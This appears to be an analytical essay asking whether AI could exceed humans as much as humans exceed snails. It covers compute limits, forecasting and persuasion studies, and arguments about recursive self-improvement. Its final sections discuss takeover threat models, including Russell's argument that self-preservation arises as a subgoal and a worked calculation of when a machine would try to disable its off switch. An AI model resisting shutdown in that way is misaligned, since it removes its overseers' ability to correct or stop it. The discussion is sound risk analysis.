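Twenty watts would allow 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second, which is 700,000 to 7 million times the number of operations per second in the estimates for the brain that Hutter cites. But an arithmetic operation on ordinary hardware erases many bits, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. If each operation erased 1,000 bits, 20 watts would allow 7 × 10^18 operations per second, which is 700 to 7,000 times the estimates for the brain. A gigawatt would allow 50 million times as many operations as 20 watts.

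Even this limit has ways around it. A computer that could run all its steps backwards wouldn't have to erase anything, and a colder computer releases less heat per bit erased, although cooling it takes energy. Engineers are still far from any of these limits. Nobody knows how much of what happens in a neuron matters for thinking, so the estimates for the brain could be badly wrong, but they would have to be wrong by a factor of hundreds or more for the brain to be close to the physical limits.

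### Why more computing may not help

More computation makes a machine more intelligent only if its program uses it well. Hutter notes that many AI programs give better answers with more time, but that on realistic learning problems the quality of their answers tends to level off below the best possible.

Pinker's point about searching through theories also applies to chess. A typical position has about 35 legal moves, so a program that searches every move needs about 35 times as much computing to search one move further ahead. Since 35^4 is about 1.5 million, a computer a million times as fast would search fewer than four moves further. The best programs search much further ahead because they ignore most moves.

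A lack of information can also limit a fast thinker. Hutter imagines speeding up an agent while its surroundings stay the same. The agent can think longer about each thing it observes, so it should make better decisions, but there may be a limit to how much they can improve with the same information. For example, a doctor who keeps studying a blurred X-ray may never learn what a sharp one would have shown.

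### Games with low and high ceilings

A careful child can learn to play noughts and crosses perfectly. Two perfect players always draw, so the most intelligent machine imaginable would do no better against that child than a simple program. Hutter uses the game to show that intelligence could have a limit. If the world consisted only of noughts and crosses, faster computers would never lead to an intelligence explosion.

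Draughts is much harder, but the best human players were close to its ceiling as well. In 1994 the program Chinook played the world champion, Marion Tinsley, and they drew six games before Tinsley withdrew because of illness. In 2007 researchers weakly solved the game, which means they found a way for either player to guarantee a draw from the starting position. AI Impacts, a project that studies the history and future of AI, points out in *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020) that a program could still improve by beating weaker players more reliably. A perfect player that always settles for a draw wins fewer games than one that sets traps.

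Chess has a higher ceiling. A player who could follow every line to the end of the game would play perfectly, but no real computer could do this. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player. Chess has roughly 10^46 legal positions and Go has about 10^170, while the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. So no machine could store the best move for every Go position, though there might be a shorter way to find it.

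The best chess programs beat human champions so decisively that human play is clearly far below the limit, but nobody knows how far below it the programs are. When they play each other from the normal starting position, nearly every game is a draw. This suggests that a perfect player might not score much better against them, even if it analyzed each position far more thoroughly.

### Beginners and champions

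Yudkowsky bases his claim that the village idiot and Einstein are close together in intelligence mainly on biology. Because people inherit a mixture of genes from two parents, any complicated brain machinery that depends on many genes has to be present in nearly everybody, or the mixing would break it up within a generation. Einstein's brain therefore had the same basic design as everyone else's. If Yudkowsky is right, we can learn little about how high intelligence can go from even the most brilliant person.

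This suggests that an AI should pass through the human range quickly, but in several games it didn't. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) estimates that programs took about 49 years to go from beginner level to superhuman level. The project found long crossings in draughts and in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) too. AI Impacts (2020) also gives figures for the video game StarCraft and for recognising what is in a picture:

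| Task | Part of the human range | Years to cross it |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | Beginner to superhuman | About 49 |
| Draughts | Beginner to superhuman | About 38 |
| Go | Beginner to superhuman | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | Beginner to high professional | About 20 |
| Image classification | Untrained to trained person | 3 |

Human chess ratings also span a wide range, from about 800 for a beginner to 2,882, the highest on record. That range of about 2,080 points is nearly three times the gap between the human record and the best programs.

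These numbers are weaker evidence against Yudkowsky's view than they look. A beginner and a champion differ mainly in practice, while the village idiot and Einstein are supposed to differ in natural ability. The number of years also depends on how many people worked on a problem and how fast computers were improving. If computing power doubled every 18 months, as in the version of Moore's law that Hutter uses, it grew about seven billionfold in 49 years. A champion's brain isn't seven billion times as powerful as a beginner's, so the extra computing power that programs had greatly overstates the difference between the two brains.

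Still, the data are a good reason not to assume that an AI at the level of an average person will surpass the experts within weeks. They don't show how far above the experts performance could go.

In *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (2017), Kaj Sotala approached that question by asking what makes someone an expert. He focused on pattern recognition, such as seeing at a glance that a chess king is in danger, and mental simulation, or imagining what will happen next. Machines could improve on people at both. AlphaZero played about 44 million games against itself while learning chess, whereas a person playing ten games a day for 60 years would play about 219,000. Sotala concluded that AI could substantially improve on human intelligence, although there are real limits to how well anyone can predict the future.

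### Chance and chaos

Nobody can predict a fair coin better than half the time, however intelligent they are. Many real events are partly like this. Suppose an event has a 70% chance of happening, given everything anyone could find out beforehand. A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of

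0.7 × (1 − 0.7)² + 0.3 × (0 − 0.7)² = 0.21.

If an event has an irreducibly random 70% chance of happening, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a Brier score (the squared error of the forecast, so lower is better) of 0.21, which is the best possible. Someone who says 60% can expect 0.22, and someone who knows nothing and says 50% can expect 0.25. The forecaster who says 60% has therefore closed three-quarters of the gap between knowing nothing and the best possible score, and no machine could beat that person by more than 0.01 on average.

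In chaotic systems, a small error at the start grows until the forecast is worthless. If errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, making our measurements a thousand times as accurate would gain us only about 20 days, because the errors would take about ten more doublings to reach the same size. In the real atmosphere the gain would be smaller, because small errors grow faster than large ones. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (September 2026) puts the present limit at about 15 days.

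### Forecasting tournaments

Nobody knows where the limit is for forecasting politics and economics, but people clearly differ in how close they get to it. Hindustan Times cites a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues of superforecasters, the people with the best records in forecasting tournaments. They predicted events 300 days ahead about as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead.

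AI has now roughly caught up with the best people at forecasting. On 5 September 2026, an AI won a forecasting contest, the Metaculus Cup, for the first time. Other AIs came second and fifth. The questions covered topics such as the price of oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. But the human entrants weren't necessarily the best in the world, and the contest covers only about four months, so it doesn't test forecasts made years ahead.

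Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the bots' score against the professionals in each season. A negative score means that the bots lost:

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October to December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January to March 2025 | −17.7 |
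| April to June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

In the latest season, the professionals' lead was far from statistically significant (p = 0.935), but four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot.

A second comparison comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench. In *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the institute announced in July 2026 that it could no longer tell several AI systems apart from superforecasters by their accuracy. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites, but its overall result fits parity better than a real lead.

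The institute last collected superforecasts in 2024 and has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although they do better in teams. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a financial interest in the answer, but the objection is sound. Good Judgment also suspects the AIs of copying market prices. One earlier model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it had seen.

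In *The copier line*, the pseudonymous Dominus (2026) examined whether any forecaster on ForecastBench could beat those prices. ForecastBench had tested 527 forecasters by 11 August. None of those with enough resolved market questions, including Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, reliably beat the price they had been given. The prices may already be close to the best anyone could do, or neither people nor AIs may be good enough yet to find the mistakes in them. Good Judgment says its superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on the US central bank's interest-rate decisions, so at least some prices can probably be improved on.

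AI may also be weaker at forecasting what would happen if a policy were adopted, which policymakers often want to know. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions like this when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. The people consulted for the article in late 2026 thought AIs were still below top superforecasters on such questions.

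None of these results shows AI far ahead of the best people. We would expect that if both were close to the limit, but also if AI were just passing the human level and still improving. The bots improved so much between mid-2025 and 2026 that the second explanation is at least as plausible. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, gives some reasons to expect more progress. For example, AIs still can't read some web pages that people can, and they are sometimes overconfident. The article also reports that an AI can do a week of the forecaster's research in half an hour. That speed makes it practical to answer many more questions, but it doesn't make each answer more accurate by the same factor.

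### Persuasion

AI is clearly more persuasive than the best people researchers have tested. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a person or an AI without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

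The human persuaders included members of the public, the top tenth or so of the entrants in a persuasion tournament, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the proposals, spent about eight hours preparing and could win up to £1,000. The table shows how far each group moved opinions compared with the control, and how much further the AIs moved them:

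| Human persuaders | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place. This reduced the gap but didn't close it, and the debaters' own improvement wasn't statistically significant. In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI by 21.3 pence.

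To apply Hawking's comparison to these results, we can give a snail a score of zero, since it can't persuade anyone. If a point is worth the same everywhere on the scale, the AI already exceeds random members of the public at this task by more (8.2 points) than they exceed the snail (4.7 points). This isn't true of the coached debaters, who score 9.7 points above the snail and only 4.1 below the AI.

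The AI's advantage came from how much it wrote. It averaged 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its factual claims fell from 37 to about 12 per conversation, and it did only as well as the coached debaters. Across the groups of people and AIs, those that made more claims changed opinions more. The number of accurate claims predicted success less well than the total number, so the AI's lead doesn't show that it understood the issues better.

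This suggests that the reader sets much of the limit. An adult who reads 240 words per minute needs more than a minute to read one of the AI's messages. If a machine wrote a thousand times as much, the reader wouldn't take in a thousand times as much. A more intelligent machine could still choose its arguments better, but the experiments don't show how much that would add.

The effects also faded. When the researchers contacted people again 5 to 10 months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4. They found no lasting effect on donations. All the conversations were in text and between strangers, so a trusted friend or a good speaker in the same room might do better against an AI. An AI that talked to someone every day might also be more persuasive.

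### Problems that take too long to compute

Some problems have a definite answer that can be found without luck or experiments, but finding it could take too much computing. Modern encryption relies on this. A 256-bit key has 2^256, or about 10^77, possible values. If testing each one erased a single bit, then by Landauer's bound trying them all at room temperature would take about 3 × 10^56 joules. The Sun would need more than 10^22 years to produce that much energy.

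A more intelligent attacker would look for a weakness in the encryption method instead of trying every key. Mathematicians haven't proved that breaking the common methods has to be hard. Their belief that it is hard rests on the failure of many clever people to do it, and a cleverer mind might succeed.

AI has already found some weaknesses in cryptography. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that on 2 December 2026, three US government bodies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries that "impact the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use". They added that there was no immediate and widespread threat. Engadget's *Tech giants advise shift to new encryption methods over impending AI threat* reports that models from Anthropic and others had made significant progress against methods based on structured lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.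 Anthropic said its results had no practical consequences for today's security systems. Experts in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) likewise see no evidence that AI has cracked modern encryption.

Computational hardness is a firm limit only where someone has proved that no shortcut exists, and mathematicians have very few such proofs for the problems people care about. Without such a proof, a problem that looks too hard for any mind may be too hard only for humans.

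### Waiting for results

Other tasks depend on experiments, and as Pinker told Aaronson, even fast thinkers have to wait for the results. Suppose a research project takes people ten years, six spent thinking and four spent waiting for results. A machine that thought infinitely fast would still need four years, so it would finish the project only 2.5 times as fast as people.

A more intelligent researcher might need fewer experiments. If one of 1,024 samples is contaminated, testing them one at a time takes about 500 tests on average. But we could mix drops from half the samples, test the mixture to learn which half contains the contaminated one, and repeat with that half until one sample is left. This always takes ten tests. No mind could guarantee an answer with fewer, because each test has only two possible results, so nine tests can distinguish at most 512 cases.

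People already know the halving method, so they have reached the limit at this task. In most of science, nobody knows the minimum number of experiments needed. We can't tell whether biologists typically do twice as many as they need or a thousand times as many, and a machine could get much further ahead of them in the second case. A machine could also replace some experiments with simulations, but only where it already knows the relevant laws well enough to trust the results.

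### Is the world more like chess or noughts and crosses?

Hutter thinks the real world is vastly richer than chess. He sees no good argument that humans are near the limit of what biology could produce, let alone what machines could reach. Humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs are more intelligent than worms, and the differences aren't only in speed. He finds it plausible that this series continues above us.

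The series alone is weak evidence, because a series near its top looks the same as one that continues. Bostrom gives a better reason to think the limits lie above human intelligence. Humans built a technological civilisation almost as soon, in evolutionary terms, as they were clever enough, so we are probably close to the minimum intelligence needed to build one. It would be a strange coincidence if that were also the highest intelligence possible.

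Hutter notes, however, that behavior once considered irrational often makes sense when we understand the person's goals. We may be better at getting what we want than we think. That could be true of everyday goals such as finding food and friends, which our ancestors pursued for a very long time. It is much less likely to be true of designing computer chips or proving theorems, which people started doing very recently in evolutionary terms.

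The claim that there is room to go far beyond human performance is therefore most secure for mathematics, programming, engineering design and games like Go, where the limits are high and a machine can check much of its own work without waiting for real-world results. The claim is false for playing noughts and crosses and for predicting fair coin tosses or the weather on a particular day next year. Nobody knows how much room there is in long-range political forecasting, persuasion over months or years, and sciences that need slow experiments.

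A machine could still be far more powerful than us without exceeding us at everything. People can't predict next year's weather any better than a snail can, but they can build a house that keeps out the rain whenever it comes.

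## Whether self-improvement could carry machines that far

In Hawking's sentence, machines far surpass us by improving themselves. An AI becomes better than people at designing AI, uses that skill to build a better AI, and the process repeats. The snail comparison depends on how far this process goes, not on whether it takes a week or a century, and even an endless series of improvements may not take machines very far.

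### Good's argument

The idea goes back to Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever", and argued roughly as follows:

1. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
2. So an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can.
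3. Those machines could design better ones in turn, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good didn't try to predict how the later machines would work. Since ultraintelligent machines would design them, he wrote, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

A machine that designs better than people do may not be able to design something better than itself. Chalmers answers this objection by pointing out that people designed the first such machine. So if it can design something more intelligent than anything people can design, it can design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning then applies to its successor.

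The words "any man" are a weak point because large teams build AI, using tools and research that other people produced. A machine could be a better designer than any individual engineer and still not match all the world's engineers working together, although many copies of it might.

A more serious problem is that the argument doesn't show how much better the machines would become. Even if every machine is better than its maker, their scores on some measure could be 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, rising forever without reaching 2, so they might never far exceed human intelligence.

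### Chalmers's premises

Chalmers's version deals with this problem. It has three premises, each on the condition that no disaster or ban gets in the way:

1. There will be AI at least as intelligent as an average person.
2. If there is, there will be AI more intelligent than the most intelligent person (AI+).
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI at least as far above that person as that person is above a mouse (AI++).

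One of his reasons for the first premise is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to do it too. For the second, he argues that people will probably create AI by a method they can extend, such as a learning algorithm, which engineers can usually improve or train for longer. Having children also creates human-level intelligence, but it can't be extended in the same way, because becoming better at it wouldn't give us geniuses.

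For the third premise, Chalmers requires each machine to exceed its maker by at least a fixed amount. If that amount is a ratio, as in his argument about the capacity G, enough steps will reach any multiple of human intelligence. To keep the steps from shrinking, he assumes that as a system becomes more intelligent, its skill at designing other intelligent systems grows at least in proportion. He calls this the proportionality thesis and considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument. It only has to hold for one kind of machine and for perhaps 100 generations.

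### How the gains add up

Humans have roughly four million times as many neurons as snails. Suppose each generation of machines scores 1.5 times as high on some measure as the generation that built it. After n generations, the score is 1.5ⁿ times the original. It passes four million times the original in the 38th generation, rising from about 3.3 million times after 37 generations to 4.9 million after 38.

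Now suppose the percentage gain halves with each generation. The first generation multiplies the score by 1.5, the next by 1.25, the next by 1.125, and so on. Every machine is still better than its maker, but the total never exceeds about 2.4 times the original score. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, describes a similar case in which each generation adds half as much as the last, so a starting score of 1 grows by ½, ¼, ⅛ and so on but never exceeds 2. In Chalmers's example of diminishing returns, gains of 10%, 5%, 2.5% and so on compound to only about 21%.

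But shrinking gains don't always produce a ceiling. If the gains are one half, one third, one quarter and so on, the total is

3/2 × 4/3 × 5/4 × ... = (n + 2)/2

after n generations, which has no limit. It's just very slow, and would need about eight million generations to reach a factor of four million.

| Gain in each generation | After 5 generations | After 38 generations | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
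| Always one half | 7.6 times | 4.9 million times | None |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, ... | 3.5 times | 20 times | None |
| 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, ... | 2.3 times | 2.4 times | About 2.4 times |

So self-improvement with diminishing returns will stop well short of Hawking's gap only if the returns diminish fast enough or the process runs out of time.

These numbers could stand for anything we choose to measure, such as how many programs a machine can write in an hour, but they don't stand for intelligence. As Walsh points out, exponential growth becomes a straight line on a logarithmic scale. On a scale of powers of ten, each 50% gain adds about 0.18, so 38 of them add about 6.7. Nobody knows where a snail falls on that scale, so we can't say whether 6.7 is more than the distance from a snail to a human.

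### Limits and omniscience

Within days, the AI researcher Thomas Dietterich answered Hawking's remark in an email quoted in Business Insider's *Stephen Hawking says we're going to get left in the dust*. Dietterich, of Oregon State University, was then president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. He thought talk of an intelligence explosion ignored "informational and computational limits to how intelligent any system (human or robotic) can become". He wrote that computers could become smarter than people, and already were in many ways, "but they will not become omniscient!"

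Dietterich is surely right that limits rule out omniscience, but Hawking's comparison doesn't require it. A machine could exceed us by more than we exceed a snail and still be ignorant of almost everything. The limits refute the comparison only if they are close to human ability, and how close they are varies by task.

Walsh makes a similar argument more cautiously. He sees no reason to think human intelligence is near a limit, but also no reason why any limit has to be far above us.

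### Getting better at getting better

Walsh, who works on AI at the University of New South Wales, predicted in 2016 that we would have superhuman machines within 30 or 40 years. He doubts only that their intelligence will grow exponentially beyond ours, and one of his strongest reasons is that doing a task well is different from being able to improve at it.

At the time, neural networks had become much better at recognising speech, largely because they were bigger and learned from more data. But none had used this ability to improve the learning algorithm, so people had to do that. People also find it much easier to get better at a particular task than at learning itself. Average performance on IQ tests rose over the last century, but slowly.

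Speech recognition suits Walsh's argument because nobody designs AI by recognising speech. Programming is a harder case for him, because an AI that programs better can help write the next AI. Chalmers can reply by applying his argument to programming ability instead of intelligence, and AI's progress in programming since 2016 has made that reply much stronger. But the reply shows only that machines can help improve machines, and Walsh could still be right that each round of help will achieve less than the last.

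Walsh also asks why an explosion should begin at the human level. The usual answer is that we are the only animals able to design new intelligence, but he says this assumes what it is supposed to prove. We may not be clever enough to build a superhuman machine. Even if we are, that machine may not be clever enough to start an explosion.

This worry resembles the suggestion that humans are at a local maximum, with no easy path to better minds. Chalmers replies that minds can vary in so many ways that it would be surprising if none of them led to better minds. He adds that designers, unlike evolution, don't have to move in small steps. They can jump straight to a better design that they see some distance away, which he calls "hill-leaping". This works only if someone can recognise the better design before building it, but engineers often can, as they did with the jet engine, which didn't come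 from small changes to the propeller.

### Thorstad's deep pond

Thorstad focuses on the assumption that gains will stay large over many generations. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond. The easy fish are caught first, and the remaining fish swim deeper and are more careful, so each catch takes longer.

His examples come from both AI and other fields. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s, fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of 18. Chips kept improving at the usual pace only because companies and governments put in far more money and labour.

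These figures also support an argument against Thorstad. If extra effort kept chips improving while ideas got harder to find, machines that do research could supply extra effort for improving AI. The outcome depends on whether they add effort faster than the problems get harder. Thorstad replies that the difficulty is in the problems themselves, no matter who works on them. He thinks anyone who predicts an intelligence explosion should give strong evidence that growth will continue despite diminishing returns, though he doesn't claim that diminishing returns make an explosion impossible.

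The pond analogy is also mainly about time, because fish that are harder to catch limit the total catch only if the pond runs out of fish or the fishermen run out of time. If the first doubling of some ability takes a year and each later doubling takes 1.5 times as long as the one before, the ability has no ceiling. But growing by a factor of four million takes 22 doublings, which would take about 15,000 years.

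Thorstad argues that bottlenecks limit self-improvement, a point he takes from the economist Philippe Aghion and colleagues. If nine-tenths of a program's work can be sped up without limit and the other tenth can't be sped up at all, the program can become at most ten times as fast. A cleverer designer will sometimes find a method that skips the slow part, but a process that has to improve by a factor of millions would have to get past one bottleneck after another.

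Thorstad also criticizes the evidence for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers supports the thesis by arguing that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing's ability led to the computer and the average person's led to nothing important. Thorstad objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Some of Turing's contemporaries may also have been more intelligent than he was but unable to design a computer, so the example is evidence about design ability, not intelligence. And we could just as well conclude from Turing's achievements that his design ability was far above average.

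Thorstad warns against extending growth curves. He cites a 1960 model in which the world's population grew so fast that it would become infinite by 2026. The actual population in 2026 is about eight billion.

### Thirty-three million times

The largest chips had about 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many. Thorstad points out that if intelligence were proportional to hardware, computers would have become 33 million times as intelligent in those 50 years. He finds this implausible, and he asks anyone who believes it to explain what "intelligent" means and why such an increase would bring extraordinary powers.

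This example makes it hard to express Hawking's comparison as a ratio of parts. The 2022 chip has more parts relative to the 1972 chip than a human brain has relative to a snail's, but hardly anyone would say the newer chip is further above the older one in intelligence than we are above snails. A process could therefore multiply a machine's hardware by four million without producing the kind of gap Hawking had in mind.

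Thorstad also cites work by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had led only to linear gains in performance at chess, Go, weather prediction and other tasks. They measured chess performance in Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. If every tenfold increase in computing adds 200 points, the ratings rise linearly, but the odds of beating a fixed opponent roughly triple each time, which is exponential growth. So one of Thorstad's examples of slow growth is also an example of fast growth when measured by the odds of winning, a scale with a definite meaning.

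This still doesn't support the proportionality thesis. Computing power has to increase tenfold to triple the odds, so the return is much less than proportionate.

### A theorem about designers

A different argument concerns what a designer must know. In *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, Samuel Alexander (2019) proves that, on one measure of intelligence, an agent is always more intelligent than any agent whose code and truthfulness it knows. The result is surprising because in ordinary engineering people often make things that outperform them.

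The measure uses ordinals, which extend counting past the finite numbers. The first infinite ordinal, ω, comes after 0, 1, 2 and all the other finite numbers, and is followed by ω + 1, ω + 2 and so on. Alexander lets computer programs stand for ordinals. A program that prints nothing stands for 0. A program that prints other programs of this kind stands for the smallest ordinal larger than all of theirs. So a program that prints the program for 0 stands for 1, and one that prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever stands for ω. Inventing programs for larger and larger ordinals takes some creativity, and an agent's intelligence is the smallest ordinal larger than all those it knows programs for.

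Suppose agent A knows agent B's code and also knows that everything B believes is true. The proof then goes like this:

1. Using B's code, A can write a program that prints every program B recognises as standing for an ordinal.
2. Since B is truthful, A knows that all of these programs really do stand for ordinals.
3. So A knows that its own program stands for an ordinal too, and this ordinal is larger than any that B can name.
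4. So A is more intelligent than B.

For example, if B knows programs for all the finite numbers but for nothing larger, A's program stands for ω.

On Alexander's measure of intelligence, a creation is always less intelligent than its designer if the designer knows its code and knows that it is truthful. Each machine in a chain built this way would therefore be less intelligent than the one before. This decline couldn't continue forever, because there is no endless descending series of ordinals. So no infinite chain of machines can exist in which each knows the code and truthfulness of the next, and this holds even if one rejects Alexander's measure.

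The assumptions limit how far the theorem applies to real machines. Alexander's agents have unlimited time to work out everything that follows from what they know, so his measure credits a designer with anything it could eventually deduce from its creation's code. A real engineer may need a thousand years to work out from a program's code what the program will do in one second. Alexander's agents also spend their time cut off from the world, listing mathematical facts, while Hawking's machines would presumably design things and run experiments.

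Real designers don't know that their creations are truthful, either. AI companies have the full code of their models but know that the models make mistakes. Alexander also describes an exception in which two designers each write part of a machine and keep their parts secret from each other. Neither knows the whole code, so the theorem doesn't rule out a machine more intelligent than both.

The theorem is more interesting as a result about trust. If a machine had to prove that a successor's mathematics was sound before building it, then in Alexander's idealised setting it could build only successors that rank below it. It could build a higher-ranking one only without that proof.

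A cautious machine might therefore decide not to continue. Chalmers thinks the most likely obstacle to an explosion is a lack of motivation. People might ban the research or lose interest in it, and machines more intelligent than us might realise that creating successors isn't in their interests. One machine willing to continue would be enough for an explosion, but Chalmers notes that others might stop it if it isn't the first of its kind.

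### AI research by AI

Machines now do some of the work of designing machines. If the new machines do this work better than the old ones, this creates a feedback loop, but it may still need people to keep it going.

A feedback loop can be useful without sustaining itself. Suppose that for every improvement people make to an AI, the AI contributes a further improvement 60% as large, that improvement leads to another 60% as large again, and so on. The total is

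1 + 0.6 + 0.36 + ... = 1/(1 − 0.6) = 2.5,

so people get two and a half times as much progress for their effort, but progress stops if they stop. If the fraction were 100% or more, the series would have no limit and the machines could continue without us.

We could learn very little about the final size of the gap from how much of the research machines do. Their share would reach its maximum of 100% whether they then got stuck at twice our ability or went on to a million times our ability. A self-improvement loop too weak to sustain itself today could become stronger, and one that sustained itself for a year could fade when the easy improvements ran out.

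Even perfect measurements of the early generations would not show how far self-improvement could go. Suppose one process gains 10% in every generation, while another starts at 10% but each later gain is 99% as large as the one before (9.9%, 9.801% and so on). After five generations, their scores would be 1.61 and 1.60 times the starting score, a difference no benchmark could reliably detect. The first process would eventually pass any score, while the second would never exceed about 17,000 times the starting score.

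We can't predict where such a process would end without knowing how far away the limits are. Forethought, a research organisation, tried to estimate this for AI software in a 2025 model of how large an intelligence explosion could be. The estimate relied largely on asking people how far software could surpass the brain's efficiency and how large they guessed the gains would be. A critic objected that the model therefore had no real evidence about its most important number. The model's author agreed that the estimates were especially speculative and that the true uncertainty was much wider than the model's range.

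Machines could also get that far without the self-improvement Hawking described. Walsh thinks we might have to program much of a superhuman machine "painfully ourselves". If people kept finding improvements at a steady rate, without any feedback from the machines, the gains could still add up to a very large gap, though it would take much longer.

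## What a gap of that size would mean for people

In the Reddit session, Hawking also wrote that the real risk from machines that far surpass us "isn't malice but competence", because a machine could do people great harm while pursuing a goal that has nothing to do with them.

### The dam and the anthill

In an exchange that Tegmark reprinted, Hawking answered a teacher of AI whose classes always end up discussing the Terminator. The teacher thought that talk of evil machines was overblown, because software has no motives and only optimises the function people wrote for it. Hawking agreed that the media often misrepresent the risk, then asked the teacher to imagine running a hydroelectric project that will flood an anthill. It would be "too bad for the ants", he wrote, even though the teacher is "probably not an evil ant-hater".

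People have done much the same to snails. In the 1970s, officials in French Polynesia released a predatory snail to control a larger species that was eating crops. The predator wiped out most of the islands' native tree snails, though nobody had wished them harm.

But people have also flooded the homes of other people. The Three Gorges Dam in China displaced more than a million people, who were presumably as intelligent as its planners. They fared better than Hawking's ants because the government could tell them to leave and didn't want to drown them. So the fate of those in the way depends largely on what the builders want and how much they care about them. The gap in intelligence mainly explains why the ants could neither foresee the flood nor object to it.

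### From intelligence to harm

Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, traces the worry to a lecture of 1951, in which Alan Turing said that we should expect machines to take control at some stage. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Some machines become far more intelligent than people.
2. They gain power over people.
3. They use it for goals that conflict with what people need.
4. People fail to stop them and suffer serious harm.

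Hawking's snail comparison concerns only intelligence. To gain power over people, a machine would also need a way to act on the world, through money, computers or people, and some use for power. Russell defines power as the ability to achieve one's objectives whatever others want or do. A machine that can only print proofs of theorems has very little of it, however intelligent it is.

A biologist in the Reddit session doubted that AI would have any use for power. Living things compete for resources because natural selection favored the ones that did, but nobody has to build a machine that way. Hawking accepted that a designed machine could have any goals, but he thought, following Omohundro, that an extremely intelligent one would probably try to survive and acquire resources, because both would help it achieve whatever goal it had.

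In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, Russell applies this to the idea that we could always switch off a dangerous machine. LeCun has said that machines won't have a self-preservation instinct unless people build one in. Russell replies that self-preservation would arise anyway as a subgoal, because "it's hard to achieve objectives if you're dead".

Whether a machine would try to stop people from switching it off depends on how likely the attempt is to work. Suppose it will finish its task unless somebody switches it off, and there is a 10% chance that somebody will. It then has a 90% chance of finishing if it leaves the switch alone. If it tries to disable the switch, it will finish if the attempt works, but people will certainly shut it down if the attempt fails. Trying is therefore worthwhile only if the attempt has more than a 90% chance of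 working. A machine with little skill at disabling the switch would leave it alone, while a more skilful one with the same goal would try to disable it. That skill needn't come with a huge lead in general intelligence.

The third step needs a conflict between human and machine goals. Russell expects one because people can't state everything they care about, and a machine with an incomplete objective will ignore whatever they left out. He compares this to genie stories in which the third wish always undoes the first two. He also agrees with Bostrom that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any goal, so a very intelligent machine wouldn't necessarily work out better goals for itself. Making a self-driving car a better driver, for example, doesn't make it refuse to go to addresses divisible by 17.

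The roboticist Rodney Brooks thinks that any program clever enough to subvert society for a goal people gave it would also understand that it was causing them problems. Russell answers that it could understand this and carry on anyway, because those problems would be "none of its concern". Tobacco companies similarly kept selling cigarettes long after they knew smoking was harmful.

Russell's picture fits a machine that maximises a fixed formula better than it fits current language models. People instruct language models in ordinary words, and the models usually infer much of what a request leaves unsaid. That makes a serious conflict of goals less certain but doesn't rule it out, since a machine can infer what people want without reliably acting on it. Russell proposes building machines that are uncertain about what people want, which would give them a reason to accept correction.

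### Snails did not build us

The comparison with snails is weakest at the fourth step, because people design AI systems, test them and decide whether to deploy them, and snails never had that kind of control over humans.

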